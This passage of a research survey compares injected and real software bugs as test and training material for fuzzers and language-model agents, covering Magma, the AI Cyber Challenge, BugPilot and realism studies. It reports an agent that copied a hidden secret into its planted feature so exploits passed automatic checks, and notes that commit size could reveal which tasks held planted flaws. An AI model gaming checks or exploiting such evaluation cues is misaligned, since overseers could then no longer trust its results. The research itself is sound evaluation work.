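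Placing bugs farther away is difficult. An injection tool would probably need the same program analysis methods that some fuzzers use, and might then favour bugs that suit those fuzzers. The study also can't show whether the fuzzers that did best on injected bugs would do best on real ones, because all eight fuzzers scored zero on the real bugs.

### Putting old vulnerabilities back

Restoring real vulnerabilities avoids the artificial triggers. Magma, a public collection for comparing fuzzers, began with 118 real bugs in seven programs. It uses fix reversal to restore the bugs in recent releases and adds a small check to each that records when an input reaches the bug and when it meets the conditions for a failure.

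*The Impact of Magma* (Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between reaching a bug (running the code that contains it), triggering it (creating the conditions for a failure) and detecting it (noticing the failure). Bundt and colleagues' fuzzers couldn't reach the `tcpdump` bugs with the options they had. They might have triggered some of the other bugs without detecting them, but crash counts can't show whether they did.

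The current version of Magma has 127 bugs in nine programs. In 24-hour tests, three fuzzers together reached 77 of them and triggered 43. AFL++, a successor to AFL, triggered 40, Honggfuzz 28 and libFuzzer 10.

These results show that fuzzers can trigger many real vulnerabilities within a day. They aren't directly comparable with the zero out of 50, because the fuzzers were newer and a triggered bug counts even if the fuzzer doesn't detect it. Magma may also be less affected by survival, because fix reversal reintroduces bugs that people have already found, including some that were easy to find.

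A restored bug can stop working as the program around it changes. *In the Magma chamber* (2025) gives an example from the image library libTIFF, where a fix had added a check that the program stays within the current row of pixels:

```
fixed:     while (n-- > 0 && npixels < imagewidth && op_offset < scanline)
restored:  while (n-- > 0 && npixels < imagewidth)
```

The restored line looks just like the developer's original mistake. But if newer code rejects the dangerous image before the program reaches that line, the mistake no longer does any harm, so it doesn't behave like the real fault.

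The 2025 study tested 32 of Magma's vulnerabilities in recent versions of their programs. Undoing the fix by hand revived 17 of them. For the other 15, the researchers also had to look for later changes that interfered, and they revived nine. About half of the interfering changes affected how the program checked or processed its input. The researchers tried only one known triggering input for each vulnerability, so a different input might have worked in some of the failed cases.

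Magma's checks add code to the original program at the site of the bug, which could help a tool find it. *FirmReBugger* (2026) describes a collection of real bugs in firmware, the software built into devices. It avoids this problem by leaving the program unmodified and replaying an input afterwards to work out which bug the input triggered.

### Planted vulnerabilities in the AI Cyber Challenge

Restored vulnerabilities again raise the problem of memorisation when the contestants are language models. This problem affected the design of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In the final in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched open-source software for vulnerabilities and tried to repair them. The systems ran for about 143 hours without human help, and each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

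In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analyse the results with help from the organisers and all seven teams. The scored part of the final contained 63 vulnerabilities, 40 in C programs and 23 in Java. The organisers made most of them by hand, drawing on historical vulnerabilities, to avoid flaws that models might have seen in training. A few were real ones they had found while preparing the challenges.

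At least one finalist had expected otherwise. A month before the event, Trail of Bits' *Buckle up, Buttercup, AIxCC's scored round is underway* (2025) said the vulnerabilities were often historical ones that the organisers had put back.

The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, later examined the flaws planted in it. *AIxCC curl details* (daniel.haxx.se, 2025) describes three nearly identical flaws, each in code for a made-up network protocol. One protocol was named "totallyfineprotocl" [sic]. For another flaw, the organisers added code that copied part of a web server's reply into a 64-byte space without checking its length.

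The missing length check is a classic C mistake, so the flaw itself is believable. The feature around it is less believable, because curl's developers would have no reason to support a protocol that doesn't exist. The maintainer found the flaws straightforward and not well hidden, and wondered why the organisers hadn't reused old vulnerabilities. Old curl vulnerabilities would fit the project better, but judging by Zhang and colleagues' account, the organisers probably avoided them because a model might recognise them.

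Some of the other planted flaws were even more obvious. At least three were backdoors marked with the word "flag", a convention from hacking contests that suggests to a reader that someone wrote the code for one. Repairing these backdoors only required deleting their code.

Many of the flaws were also easy to find without a language model. Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzers on the relevant parts of each project for up to six hours at a time, repeating the experiment three times. The fuzzers found 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C but only four of the 23 in Java. Java inputs often had to follow stricter formats, which random changes tend to break.

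The organisers deliberately made some of the flaws easy to find. The network analyser Wireshark and two other projects contained 21 of the 63 flaws, and the organisers designed most of those to test how well systems repaired flaws and recognised duplicates. The 34 are therefore not evidence that people can't plant difficult vulnerabilities. The finalists' systems found another 22 that the fuzzers missed. Triggering some of these required a correctly structured PDF or text in a particular encoding, which a language model can often work out from the source code.

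### Telling planted flaws by the size of the commit

In 32 of the challenges, the systems received a commit (a recorded set of changes to a project) and had to look for vulnerabilities in the new code. Eight of these commits contained no planted vulnerability, and the organisers included them only to see whether the systems would discover unknown real ones. Zhang and colleagues report the sizes of both groups:

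| Type of commit | Number | Changed lines |
|---|---|---|
| With a planted vulnerability | 24 | 163 to 1,407 |
| Without a planted vulnerability | 8 | 3,200 to more than a million |

A system could have classified all 32 commits correctly, without reading any code, by labelling those with fewer than 2,000 changed lines as planted. If size were unrelated to planting, the chance of the eight empty commits also being the eight largest would be about 1 in 10.5 million.

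Zhang and colleagues don't draw this conclusion or report that any team used the pattern. It would have been hard to discover during the final, because the systems had no information about which commits were empty. But the organisers are releasing the challenges publicly, so a future model could learn the pattern from them.

There may have been good practical reasons for the difference in size. Small commits are easier to write by hand, and large ones give systems more code to find something new in. Even so, the difference shows that carefully made flaws can be recognisable from their surroundings. A more convincing set would include small commits without planted flaws and large ones with them, so that size did not indicate which commits had been given a flaw.

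### Planted flaws and unknown real ones

The systems also found real vulnerabilities that nobody had known about. Zhang and colleagues count 25 in ten projects, and every team found at least one. The systems produced patches for 12 of the 25.

These discoveries show that the systems could do more than recognise planted flaws, but they are of little help in comparing planted flaws with real ones. The scored challenges contained 63 known vulnerabilities, so it is possible to calculate what share a system found. Nobody knows how many previously unknown ones the same projects contained, so the 25 might be nearly all of them or a small fraction. Zhang and colleagues also don't compare the planted and real flaws in size, appearance or difficulty.

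The repair rates are also hard to compare. The systems patched 48% of the real vulnerabilities they found. In separate tests, two language-model agents correctly repaired 31 and 33 of the 63 planted ones, or about half. But those agents received an input that triggered each flaw and had several attempts to repair it. During the final, the systems had to produce their own triggering inputs while working on many other problems, and several had technical failures.

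Unknown real flaws can also make planted ones harder to find. Curl's maintainer suspected that the teams' biggest obstacle was the number of other possible problems their tools reported, some correct and some not. A separate AI tool had recently reported more than 600 possible issues to curl's developers. In a large project, teams have to pick a planted flaw out from all of these, whereas in a small, clean program it may be the only suspicious thing.

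The systems remained useful after the competition. OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, reports that Team Atlanta, which won the final, has since used a related system to discover 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects. Another finalist, 42-b3yond-6ug, found 12 in the Linux kernel and related components and 10 elsewhere. Practising on planted flaws evidently didn't stop the teams from building tools that work on real software. How much the planted flaws helped is harder to judge, because the teams kept developing their systems and language models became much better at finding vulnerabilities in early 2026.

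## Training models on injected faults and testing them on real ones

A transfer test measures whether practice on injected faults helps with real ones, under more controlled conditions than a competition. Researchers train a model on injected faults, then measure how well it finds or repairs real ones. If the injected faults resemble real faults in the ways that matter for these tasks, the training should improve the model's performance on real faults.

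### Why transfer results are hard to interpret

Suppose a model finds 60% of real bugs, and 70% after extra training on 5,000 injected ones. The improvement may have come from the injected bugs being realistic, from having 5,000 more examples of any kind, or from the labels, which are unusually reliable for injected bugs. A model that repairs bugs may also have improved by learning something unrelated to the faults, such as how to run a project's tests. A good experiment therefore includes a second model that gets the same amount of training on a different kind of fault.

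Poor results on real code are also hard to interpret. Many early researchers made both their training and test data by injecting bugs into correct programs. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (2022) reports that these detectors often scored above 90% on their own tests, but that fewer than 10% of their warnings were correct when they scanned real repositories. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between the injected and real bug distributions.

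That mismatch can include how rare bugs are, as well as what they look like. Suppose 100 of 10,000 functions contain a bug, and a detector correctly classifies 90% of the buggy functions and 90% of the bug-free ones. It flags 90 buggy functions and 990 bug-free ones, so only about 8% of its warnings are right. Precision would fall this low even if every injected bug were a perfect copy of a real one.

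The paper's remedy is to train a detector first on injected bugs and then on real ones, which worked well for the three bug types studied. The injected bugs evidently helped the detector learn the general task, even though they were a poor guide to which code in a real project was likely to be wrong.

### Vulnerabilities built from templates

The Juliet test suite is a large collection of artificial vulnerabilities from NIST, the US standards agency. Ram, Horner and colleagues (2026) explain in *GraftyVul* that it consists of C and Java programs generated from templates, each built around a particular path for data or control. A template might read a number from a network message, pass it through two functions and use it as an array index without checking it. Juliet covers 118 types of weakness, and the flaws in its programs are known in advance. But a model trained on such programs can do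 well by learning the templates.

Benchmark scores can greatly overstate how well vulnerability detectors perform on more realistic data. *Data and Context Matter* reports that two well-known early detectors, VulDeePecker and SySeVR, had F1 scores of 85.4% and 84.4% on benchmark datasets, but 12.18% and 19.05% on ReVeal, a more realistic collection. (F1 combines the share of warnings that are correct with the share of vulnerabilities found.)

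Artificial code is only one possible reason for the drop. *Data and Context Matter* also lists mislabelled examples, duplicates and uneven class sizes among the suspected causes. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Li, Bui and colleagues, 2025) points out that ReVeal has far more harmless code than vulnerable code. That imbalance alone would lower an F1 score.

### A gain measured mostly on synthetic code

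Li and colleagues built a system to produce more training examples of rare vulnerabilities, in which language models play four roles. One invents an application and a way to attack it, another writes a function containing the flaw, a third finds and repairs it, and a fourth compares the two versions. For each of 25 dangerous types of weakness, the team added 100 of these examples to a training set of about 39,000 real vulnerable functions.

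In the first version of the study, from July 2025, Li and colleagues reported that the extra examples raised the accuracy of UniXcoder, a small code model, from 76.7% to 87.4%. The task was to distinguish vulnerable functions from repaired ones, and random guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

According to the revised version, however, only 190 of the 1,050 vulnerable test functions came from real software. The other 860 came from the system that had produced the extra training examples. If the July test set had the same mix, a 13-point gain on the synthetic functions would have produced the whole improvement, even with no gain on the real ones.

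The revised version reports the two parts separately, using a different model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B:

| Source of the test functions | Vulnerable functions | Accuracy without extra examples | Accuracy with extra examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real software | 190 | 88.1% | 93.2% |
| The same generator | 860 | 78.5% | 88.8% |

Some of the gain carried over to real code, where it was about half as large as on synthetic code. Five points on the real part is about 19 of 380 functions, since each vulnerable function has a repaired counterpart. The starting score also varied by a few points between training runs, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

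The real functions also cover a narrow range. Of the 190, 149 contain SQL injection, command injection or cross-site scripting, all weaknesses in which a program treats untrusted text as code. The other 41 cover four more types, and the remaining 14 types in the test have no real examples. Li and colleagues report one of their largest gains, from 58.7% to 86.3%, for hard-coded credentials, one of those 14 types. That gain shows only that the model got better at recognising the generator's own hard-coded passwords.

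More data probably doesn't fully explain the improvement on real code. In the July version, the team also trained UniXcoder on all the public datasets combined, which gave it more but noisier examples, and it scored only 64.7%. Cleaner labels and a better balance of types could still explain the gain. To rule them out, the team would have needed to add the same number of carefully checked real vulnerabilities and compare the results.

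The same study shows that training on real vulnerabilities can fail as badly as training on artificial ones. After training on BigVul, a collection from developers' commits, Qwen2.5-Coder scored 70.3% on held-out BigVul functions but 49.3% on the real part of the new test. Only about a quarter of BigVul's entries are valid vulnerability fixes.

A second collection, Real-Vul, produced an even larger drop, from 96.7% to 50.0%. It pairs vulnerable functions with unrelated harmless ones, so a model can score well by learning what risky code generally looks like. That helps little in telling a vulnerable function from its own repaired version, which may differ by a single check. Real-Vul contains no injected faults, so a similar drop with injected faults would not by itself show that their artificiality was the cause.

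### Moving real vulnerabilities into other programs

Ram and colleagues rebuild real vulnerabilities in different programs, which they call grafting. The originals come from Nullify, a security company that scans its clients' software. One language-model agent describes how the original flaw works, a second plans a similar feature for the new program, and a third writes that feature. A fourth then has to exploit the new flaw, and a fifth checks that it matches the original.

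One of their examples starts with a service that creates database users:

```
original:  CREATE USER {name} WITH PASSWORD '{password}'
graft:     CREATE ROLE {name} WITH PASSWORD '{password}' LOGIN
```

Both programs insert the password directly into a database command, so an attacker can type a quotation mark to end the password early and then add their own commands. The original vulnerability was in a service for setting up databases, while the injected one is in a web application that creates accounts for client companies.

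To check that each flaw worked, Ram and colleagues hid a secret value in the program where ordinary users couldn't reach it. The exploit had to read or change the secret in the altered program and fail to do so in the original. Of 1,361 completed attempts, 301 passed. People inspected those 301 and found that in 89 of them, the agent writing the flaw had located the secret and copied it into the new feature, so the exploit worked without a genuine vulnerability. The researchers removed these and kept the other 212.

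The 89 had all passed automatic checks, which is a warning for anyone who uses an agent to plant flaws. The researchers also told the agent to cheat, to see what their checks would miss. Contrived vulnerabilities were the hardest to catch, and a third of the attempts to make them produced an invalid sample that passed.

Ram and colleagues measured how closely the grafts resembled their sources in three ways. First, they had a language model summarise each vulnerability's mechanism, the sensitive operation it reaches and the feature around it, then used software to compare the summaries. A graft and its true source scored as more similar than an unrelated pair 93.9% of the time. The same technique gave only 62.8% on the code itself, which is unsurprising when a flaw has moved from, say, Python to Java.

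The second measure was how often the software ranked the true source first among all the candidates. It did so for 16% of the grafts, compared with 0.47% by chance. This is compatible with the 93.9%, because a source ranked above 94% of about 200 other candidates still has about a dozen ahead of it. Three people also matched 42 grafts to ten possible sources and were right 59.5% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing.

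The summary scores are partly circular because the summaries cover the mechanism, sensitive operation and feature, and the checking agent had already rejected grafts that differed from the source in any of these. The human result is more independent, though the people also worked from a model's descriptions of the original flaws.

None of this shows that a graft looks natural in its host program, because even a crude copy of a vulnerability, placed where it serves no purpose, could match its source very well. The host programs were demonstration and reference applications, two of which the team wrote to host grafts, so they are tidier than most production software. Ram and colleagues tested a commercial repair tool on the grafts but didn't train a model on them, so it isn't known whether training on grafts would transfer better than training on vulnerabilities written from scratch.

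### Deliberate and accidental bugs for software agents

BugPilot provides the best-controlled comparison of different kinds of training fault. Sonwane and colleagues trained agents to repair whole projects and tested them on the 500 real tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The training faults came from SWE-smith, from an agent told to write bugs, from an agent that broke something by mistake while adding a feature, and from R2E-Gym, a collection made by reversing developers' commits.

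| Collection | How the faults arose | Tokens in the change | Files changed | Repaired by Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Real issues | 394 | 1.2 | 70.8% |
| R2E-Gym | Reversed commits | 353 | 2.6 | 63.5% |
| SWE-smith | Rules and model rewrites | 598 | 1.2 | 65.9% |
| Deliberate | Agent told to add a bug | 435 | 1.3 | 54.6% |
| Accidental | Agent adding a feature | 4,376 | 4.2 | 41.4% |

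The 70.8% was measured with different agent software. The comparable figure is 66.9%, so the repair rate for accidental bugs was about 25 points lower, not 29. Accidental bugs also weren't the hardest for every model. GPT-4o repaired 18.5% of them and 13.4% of the deliberate ones.

The accidental bugs had a similar mix of types to human-written changes, but a language model sorted the bugs into types, and some of its decisions look doubtful. For example, the published examples of bugs caused by wrongly copied or shared data include a test that failed because the colour contrast of a display style had improved.

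The accidental bugs differed greatly in size from the real ones, partly because the prompt required a complex edit with related changes in at least two files. About half of the affected files were new, and about half of the added lines were documentation.

The size comparison is also a little unfair, because the 394 tokens for the real tasks are only the developer's repair, while the 4,376 tokens for the accidental bugs are the whole change that introduced the fault. A developer's mistake may also have been introduced in a large new feature and needed only a few lines to fix. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to trace each real bug back to the commit that introduced it.

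Some of the accidental bugs are hardly bugs. In one, the agent added a technology category to Faker, a library that generates made-up data, and a test failed because it expected the exact old list of categories. The automatically written bug report then described the extra category as a fault, so an agent could "repair" the program by removing a working feature. The colour-contrast test was similar, since its failure message was written to congratulate the developer on the improvement. Sonwane and colleagues don't say how many tasks are like this, but they could account for some of the difficulty.

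### What the accidental bugs added to training

For the main training experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 attempted the repairs, and the team trained a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, on records of its successful attempts. The model first learned from about 5,600 repairs of R2E-Gym and SWE-smith faults. Separate copies then received 1,200 more repairs from one of the four collections. The table shows how each did over three runs on the real tasks:

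| Extra training | Average repaired | Repaired at least once | Repaired all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 63.8% | 37.0% |
| R2E-Gym | 50.7% | 63.6% | 36.6% |
| SWE-smith | 50.5% | 64.6% | 36.6% |
| Deliberate bugs | 49.9% | 65.0% | 33.0% |
| Accidental bugs | 51.9% | 64.4% | 39.4% |

The amount of data can't explain why the accidental bugs did best, because every copy got the same number of extra repairs. Novelty can't easily explain it either, since the deliberate bugs were also new to the model and brought no average gain. But the advantage is small. Two percentage points is about ten of the 500 tasks, and the lead over R2E-Gym is about six tasks.

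The result also did not repeat in a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, whose score fell from 41.1% to 40.4% after the same training on accidental bugs. It improved to 42.2% with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts the repairs itself and gets a reward for success. Sonwane and colleagues' statement that the smaller model follows the same trend is true only for reinforcement learning and for training on a larger mixture of all the collections except the deliberate bugs.

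If the accidental bugs helped because they span several files, the benefit should be clearest on real tasks that also span several files. SWE-bench Verified has 40 such tasks, so three runs give 120 attempts. The model succeeded once without extra training, twice after training on accidental bugs and three times after training on more SWE-smith faults. These counts are far too small to rank the collections, but they don't support the idea that training on multi-file bugs taught the model to handle multi-file repairs.

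The choice of teacher mattered much more than the choice of bugs. Qwen3-32B repaired 25% of the real tasks before this training and 49.9% after training on Claude's repairs of R2E-Gym and SWE-smith faults. In a similar experiment with GPT-5 as the teacher, the student reached only 31.4%, even though GPT-5 had repaired more of the bugs than Claude had. Sonwane and colleagues suspect that GPT-5's records were less useful because they contained almost no written reasoning between steps.

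Much of what transfers to real repairs may therefore be the routine of reading the report, finding the relevant code, making a change and checking it, which a model can practise on quite artificial faults. The training results are good evidence that injected faults are useful, but weak evidence that they are realistic. The two-point gain from accidental bugs is too small and inconsistent to show that they are better because they are more natural.

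It is also hard to separate the effect of bugs being accidental from the effect of the instructions in this experiment. The prompt for deliberate bugs steered the agent towards shared data and called for faults that a developer could diagnose only with debugging tools. Deliberate bugs might have made better training material if the agent had been told to imitate ordinary oversights.

### Deliberate bugs with a plausible excuse

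Baidu's Qianfan Team (2026) describe something close to this in *SWE-Hub*, a system for producing training tasks in many programming languages. It extends the SWE-smith approach to produce large numbers of simple faults. For more complicated faults, an agent finds code that other parts of the project depend on and picks an innocent reason to rewrite it, such as making it faster or tidier. The rewrite has to look sensible locally but break something that code elsewhere relies on.

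Suppose a function returns a list of customers in the order they joined, and a billing program elsewhere gives a loyalty discount to the first customer on the list, assuming that account is the oldest. Someone then rewrites the function with a faster data structure that doesn't preserve the order. The function still returns the right customers, but the billing program now gives the discount to the wrong one. The billing code hasn't changed, so a developer who starts there has to trace the error back to the rewritten function.

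The agent can also spread a fault over several files, for example by moving only some of them to a new format. A second agent then writes a bug report that describes the symptoms without naming the faulty code or suggesting a fix. The reports vary in style, from brief complaints to long error logs.

These faults should be closer in form to developers' mistakes than a flipped comparison sign is, and unlike BugPilot's accidental bugs, they don't require adding a large new feature. The Qianfan Team argue this from the design of their method, but they don't compare the faults with real ones or show that training on them improves repairs of real bugs more than training on simpler faults does.

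SWE-smith and BugPilot share a weakness: each keeps a fault only if an existing test fails, so it discards the mistakes most likely to reach users. The Qianfan Team suggest having the system write a new test whenever a plausible fault passes the existing ones. The new test would fail on the faulty version and pass on the original, so the system could keep some of the subtle faults it now discards.

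## Whether people and models can tell injected bugs from real ones

The Qianfan Team bases its case for its injected faults on how its system makes them. A more direct check is to mix injected bugs with real ones, hide where each came from, and ask people or models to tell which are which. If the judges do no better than guessing, the injected bugs are probably a good imitation, at least in the parts the judges could see.

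### What counts as guessing

A judge's accuracy should be compared with 50% only if half of the bugs are real. With 80 real bugs and 20 injected ones, a judge who always answers "real" scores 80%. Even with an equal mix, researchers should report the scores for real and injected bugs separately, because judges may favour one answer.

A score close to 50% may also mean only that the test was small. Suppose a judge who can pick the right label 60% of the time labels 20 bugs. The judge needs at least 15 correct answers to beat guessing by the usual statistical standard, and has only about a one-in-eight chance of getting them. Otherwise, the researchers would find no significant difference, even though the judge can tell the bugs apart better than chance.

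### Eleven people and 377 labels

Pham, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Synth*, had a language model write parts of Python programs again from their headers and descriptions, and kept the versions that failed a test. Eleven people with Python experience then judged bugs from a pool of 200 of these and 200 real bugs from GitHub. For each bug, they saw a piece of the faulty code, a working fix, the error log and a short description by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They gave 377 labels, or about 34 each:

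| | Answered "real" | Answered "injected" | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels on real bugs (193) | 125 | 68 | 64.77% |
| Labels on injected bugs (184) | 101 | 83 | 45.11% |
| All labels (377) | 226 | 151 | 55.17% |

The participants answered "real" 59.9% of the time, which is why they scored below the 50% expected from coin flips on the injected bugs. Someone who answered "real" equally often but at random would get about 59.9% of the real bugs right and 40.1% of the injected ones. The participants beat both figures by about five percentage points, so they may have noticed a slight difference between real and injected bugs.

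The score was 5.17 percentage points above 50%, which could have been luck. If all 377 labels are independent, the standard error for a guesser's score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 377), or about 2.6 percentage points. The result is therefore about two standard errors above chance, right at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

But 34 labels from one person are less informative than 34 labels from different people, because one person brings the same skill, or the same mistaken theory, to every bug. Even a correlation of 0.05 between labels from the same person would multiply the variance by 1 + 33 × 0.05, or about 2.7. The standard error would rise to about 4.2 points, and the score would be only 1.2 standard errors above chance.

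Pham and colleagues conclude that people found the injected bugs difficult to distinguish from real ones. That is fair, though the result leans slightly towards a visible difference. The difference may have been in the fixes rather than the bugs. The recorded fixes for the injected bugs came from a language model's successful repairs, and if participants saw them, some may have recognised a model's style. The descriptions could have made real and injected bugs harder to tell apart, since the same model described them all.

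### Comparisons without real bugs

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports nearly the same accuracy from a smaller test. Experts with more than five years of Python experience saw only a task description and a faulty program, and decided whether the bug was natural or came from a language model. They judged 100 programs from the benchmark and 100 supposedly natural ones, matched by subject and number of bugs. They were right 55.0% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.1% to 61.7%, p = 0.179).

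The paper finds no evidence that experts can reliably tell the two groups apart. But if the experts' true accuracy were 55%, a test with 200 labels would reach statistical significance only about one time in four. The interval also includes accuracies above 60%.

A bigger problem is that the supposedly natural bugs came from *DebugBench*, for which Tian, Ye and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to add errors to working solutions from the programming site LeetCode. The appendix that reports the expert study even describes DebugBench as synthetic. The experts were comparing two sets of model-written bugs, so their score is no evidence about real bugs.

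Tian and colleagues used GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet to judge how realistic their DebugBench bugs were. The models compared these bugs with bugs of the same type from QuixBugs, a collection that grew out of a debugging contest. For each pair, they saw both programs with an explanation of each bug and chose the bug more likely to occur in practice. GPT-4 preferred the DebugBench bug in 57.1% of comparisons and Claude in 53.1%.

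GPT-4 was judging its own output, which might have biased the results in its favor. The contest bugs are also a doubtful standard for the bugs developers introduce by accident. Like the expert study, this comparison is now mainly of historical interest.

In the largest human study of injected bugs, *Challenging Bug Prediction and Repair Models with Synthetic Bugs*, Ibrahimzada, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed 97 people original code beside mutants that the existing tests had missed. The mutants came from BugFarm, the team's own tool, and from μBERT and LEAM. Participants judged whether each mutant was a bug or equivalent to the original, not whether it looked like a real bug. Each of the 300 mutants received three labels. Of the 900 labels, 487 were "bug", 384 were "equivalent" and 29 were "maybe".

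By majority vote, the participants judged 143 of the 300 mutants to be bugs. Each label took about 19 minutes on average, and they found BugFarm's mutants the hardest to judge. This suggests that it is hard to tell whether a small change does any harm, even with the original code for comparison. But the sample contained no real bugs, so the study didn't test whether participants could tell injected bugs from real ones.

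### Injected bugs that look more realistic than real ones

Judges can also find injected bugs more convincing than real ones. For *SWE-at-Scale*, three software engineers compared injected bugs with real ones from SWE-bench Verified. They saw a bug report and a code change for each, and chose the bug they would be more likely to encounter at work. A majority chose the injected bug in 55.9% of cases for one version of the system and 61.2% for another.

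When bugs arose as a model rewrote code from its description, the engineers chose the injected bug at most 51.8% of the time. They chose it much less often when a model was told directly to insert one. This fits the idea that models produce more natural bugs when they are trying to write correct code, although the highest-scoring system learned from reversed bug fixes.

If the injected and real bugs looked the same, the engineers would choose each about half the time, so a rate of 61.2% rather than 51.8% doesn't mean the imitation was better. Someone who knew that engineers preferred the injected bugs could identify the real one in 61.2% of pairs by picking the bug they found less convincing. The bug reports may explain part of the preference. A language model wrote the reports for the injected bugs, and they may have been clearer than those people post on GitHub.

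### A test designed to show similarity

Qi, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a much stronger test in *WitnessGym*. They had an agent inject ten types of bug, taken from a public library of code checks, into six Java projects. The types included inverted conditions and typing mistakes in methods that compare objects. They then matched 700 injected bugs with 700 historical bugs from the same projects, with edits of similar size.

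Two language models, GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6, acted as judges and saw only the code change that turned the working version into the faulty one. In the main test, they chose the more realistic of two changes, one injected and one real. Each model judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, so a bias toward the first option couldn't improve its score.

GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the real change in 51.64% and 52.14% of comparisons, but the paper's text doesn't make clear which score belongs to which model.

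Qi and colleagues used an equivalence test that treated any accuracy between 45% and 55% as close enough to guessing, and required the whole 90% confidence interval to fall inside that range. Both models met this standard. The SWE-Synth result would not have met it, because its interval would be roughly 51% to 59% even if all its labels were independent.

The team calculated the intervals by resampling whole groups of related judgments, so repeated judgments of the same change didn't count as independent evidence. To check that the models could notice something odd, they also added conspicuous artefacts to 100 of the injected changes, and the models' accuracy rose to 92.0% and 84.5%.

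This is good evidence that two capable models couldn't separate these injected changes from real ones by reading the edits alone, although one supplementary measure for Claude went slightly outside the permitted range. The artefact check shows only that the models notice obvious clues, so they may still have missed subtle ones.

The models also judged every change in a fresh session, without labelled examples to learn from. A classifier trained on hundreds of injected and real changes might find a pattern that neither model noticed. An agent that came across several of these bugs in one project might notice that the same few types recur.

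### Traces of the injection process

Some injected bugs are recognisable because the injection process left an artefact, a trace that has little to do with the mistake itself. These artefacts are often names. When GPT-4 had to add a reference to a nonexistent object, it sometimes called the object `undefined`. In another program, it added a call to `doSomething()`. A developer who forgets to define an object would normally have given it a meaningful name, such as `customerList`.

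Comments can be even more revealing. Tian and colleagues told GPT-4 not to comment on its bugs and filtered out programs whose comments gave the bug away. Three programmers then inspected 180 cases and found that 93.2% resembled bugs from real debugging and had no obvious clues.

*BuggyMLE* (2026) presents injected bugs in machine-learning code with realism scores from 1 to 5. The bugs that score 1 are open sabotage, with invented comments to justify it. Those that score 2 or 3 use a familiar operation in the wrong place, such as shuffling a model's inputs without their labels. The most realistic ones look like honest mistakes. One confuses the positions of sorted values with their ranks:

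```
scores:            30, 10, 20
sorted positions:   1,  2,  0
ranks:              2,  0,  1
```

The sorted positions, counted from 0, show where to find the lowest, middle and highest scores, while the ranks show where each score comes in the order. A standard sorting function returns the positions, and a programmer can apply it a second time to get the ranks. A programmer can easily forget the second step, and the program will still run without an error message.

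A sudden change of style is harder to filter out than a comment. In *Beyond Single Bugs*, Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite source files to add between one and nine vulnerabilities. They asked the model to make subtle changes and leave no comments or clues, but warn that the process may still leave changes of style that other models could use as clues.

One of their results may be a sign of this. The original C files were 7,500 to 10,000 tokens long, and the models could choose from 25 types of weakness. In files with one injected vulnerability, GPT-4o-mini named the right type and no others 89.9% of the time. It raised practically no false alarms, which is surprising for so much code. The vulnerabilities may have stood out from the rest of the file, or they may just have been simple. The study had no real vulnerabilities for comparison, so it can't distinguish between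 these explanations.

### What the judges couldn't see

The judges in the comparisons of whole bugs saw far less than an agent can find in a repository:

| Study | Judges | What they saw | What they decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pham and colleagues | 11 people | Code snippet, fix, error log and description | Real or injected |
| *Precise Debugging Benchmark* | Python experts | Task description and faulty program | Natural or injected |
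| Ibrahimzada and colleagues | 97 people | Original code and mutant | Bug or equivalent |
| Tian and colleagues | Two models | Two faulty programs with explanations | Which was likelier in practice |
| *SWE-at-Scale* | Three engineers | Two bug reports with code changes | Which was likelier at work |
| Qi and colleagues | Two models | Code changes only | Which was more realistic, or where one came from |

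In a snippet, a missing permission check may look like an ordinary oversight. But an agent with the whole repository can see whether every similar function has the check and whether any code calls the faulty one. If the project's history is available, the agent can also look up when the check was removed and what reason was given in the commit message. For a well-known open-source project, it might compare the code with the public version and find the planted change.

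Some clues lie outside the faulty code, such as the commit sizes in the AI Cyber Challenge. Qi and colleagues matched real and injected edits by size, which is a sensible way to test the edits themselves but removes a clue that an agent might have in practice.

No known test from 2025 or 2026 measures how well people, models or trained classifiers can tell injected bugs from real ones when they have access to the whole repository. One may exist, but the near-chance scores so far apply only to isolated code. Access to the surrounding project should make injected bugs easier to recognise, but nobody seems to have measured by how much. Noticing an odd bug would not necessarily make an agent aware that it is being evaluated, since it could attribute the bug to a careless developer.

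## Whether injected bugs are as hard for language models as real ones

An injected bug can look exactly like a developer's mistake and still be easier to find or repair. Fuzzers found hundreds of injected bugs in old programs and none of the real ones, although the experiments partly favoured the injected bugs. Results for language models are mixed. Models reviewing hardware designs missed real bugs more often than mutants, but models repairing Java programs did better on real vulnerabilities than on artificial ones. The method of injection, the size of the surrounding change and whether the model had memorised the fix explain much of the difference between these results.

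### Two bugs in the same design

The cleanest comparison is in *RTLReviewBench*, by Yasir Mahmud. Mahmud gave language models a specification and one module of code describing a digital circuit. The models had to decide, without running the code, whether the module was correct.

For each of 42 designs, twelve models reviewed a correct version, a version with a real bug and a mutant. They missed the real bug in 28 of 504 reviews (5.6%) and the mutant in 9 of 504 (1.8%).

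Mahmud could pair each review of a real bug with the same model's review of the mutant for the same design. A pair doesn't show which was harder if the model caught both or missed both, so McNemar's test, which he used, counts only the pairs with different results. Suppose the models missed both versions in three cases. That would leave 25 pairs in which they missed only the real bug and 6 in which they missed only the mutant. If the two kinds were equally hard, each of these 31 pairs would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would happen less than once in 1,000 tries. Mahmud reports a p-value in that range.

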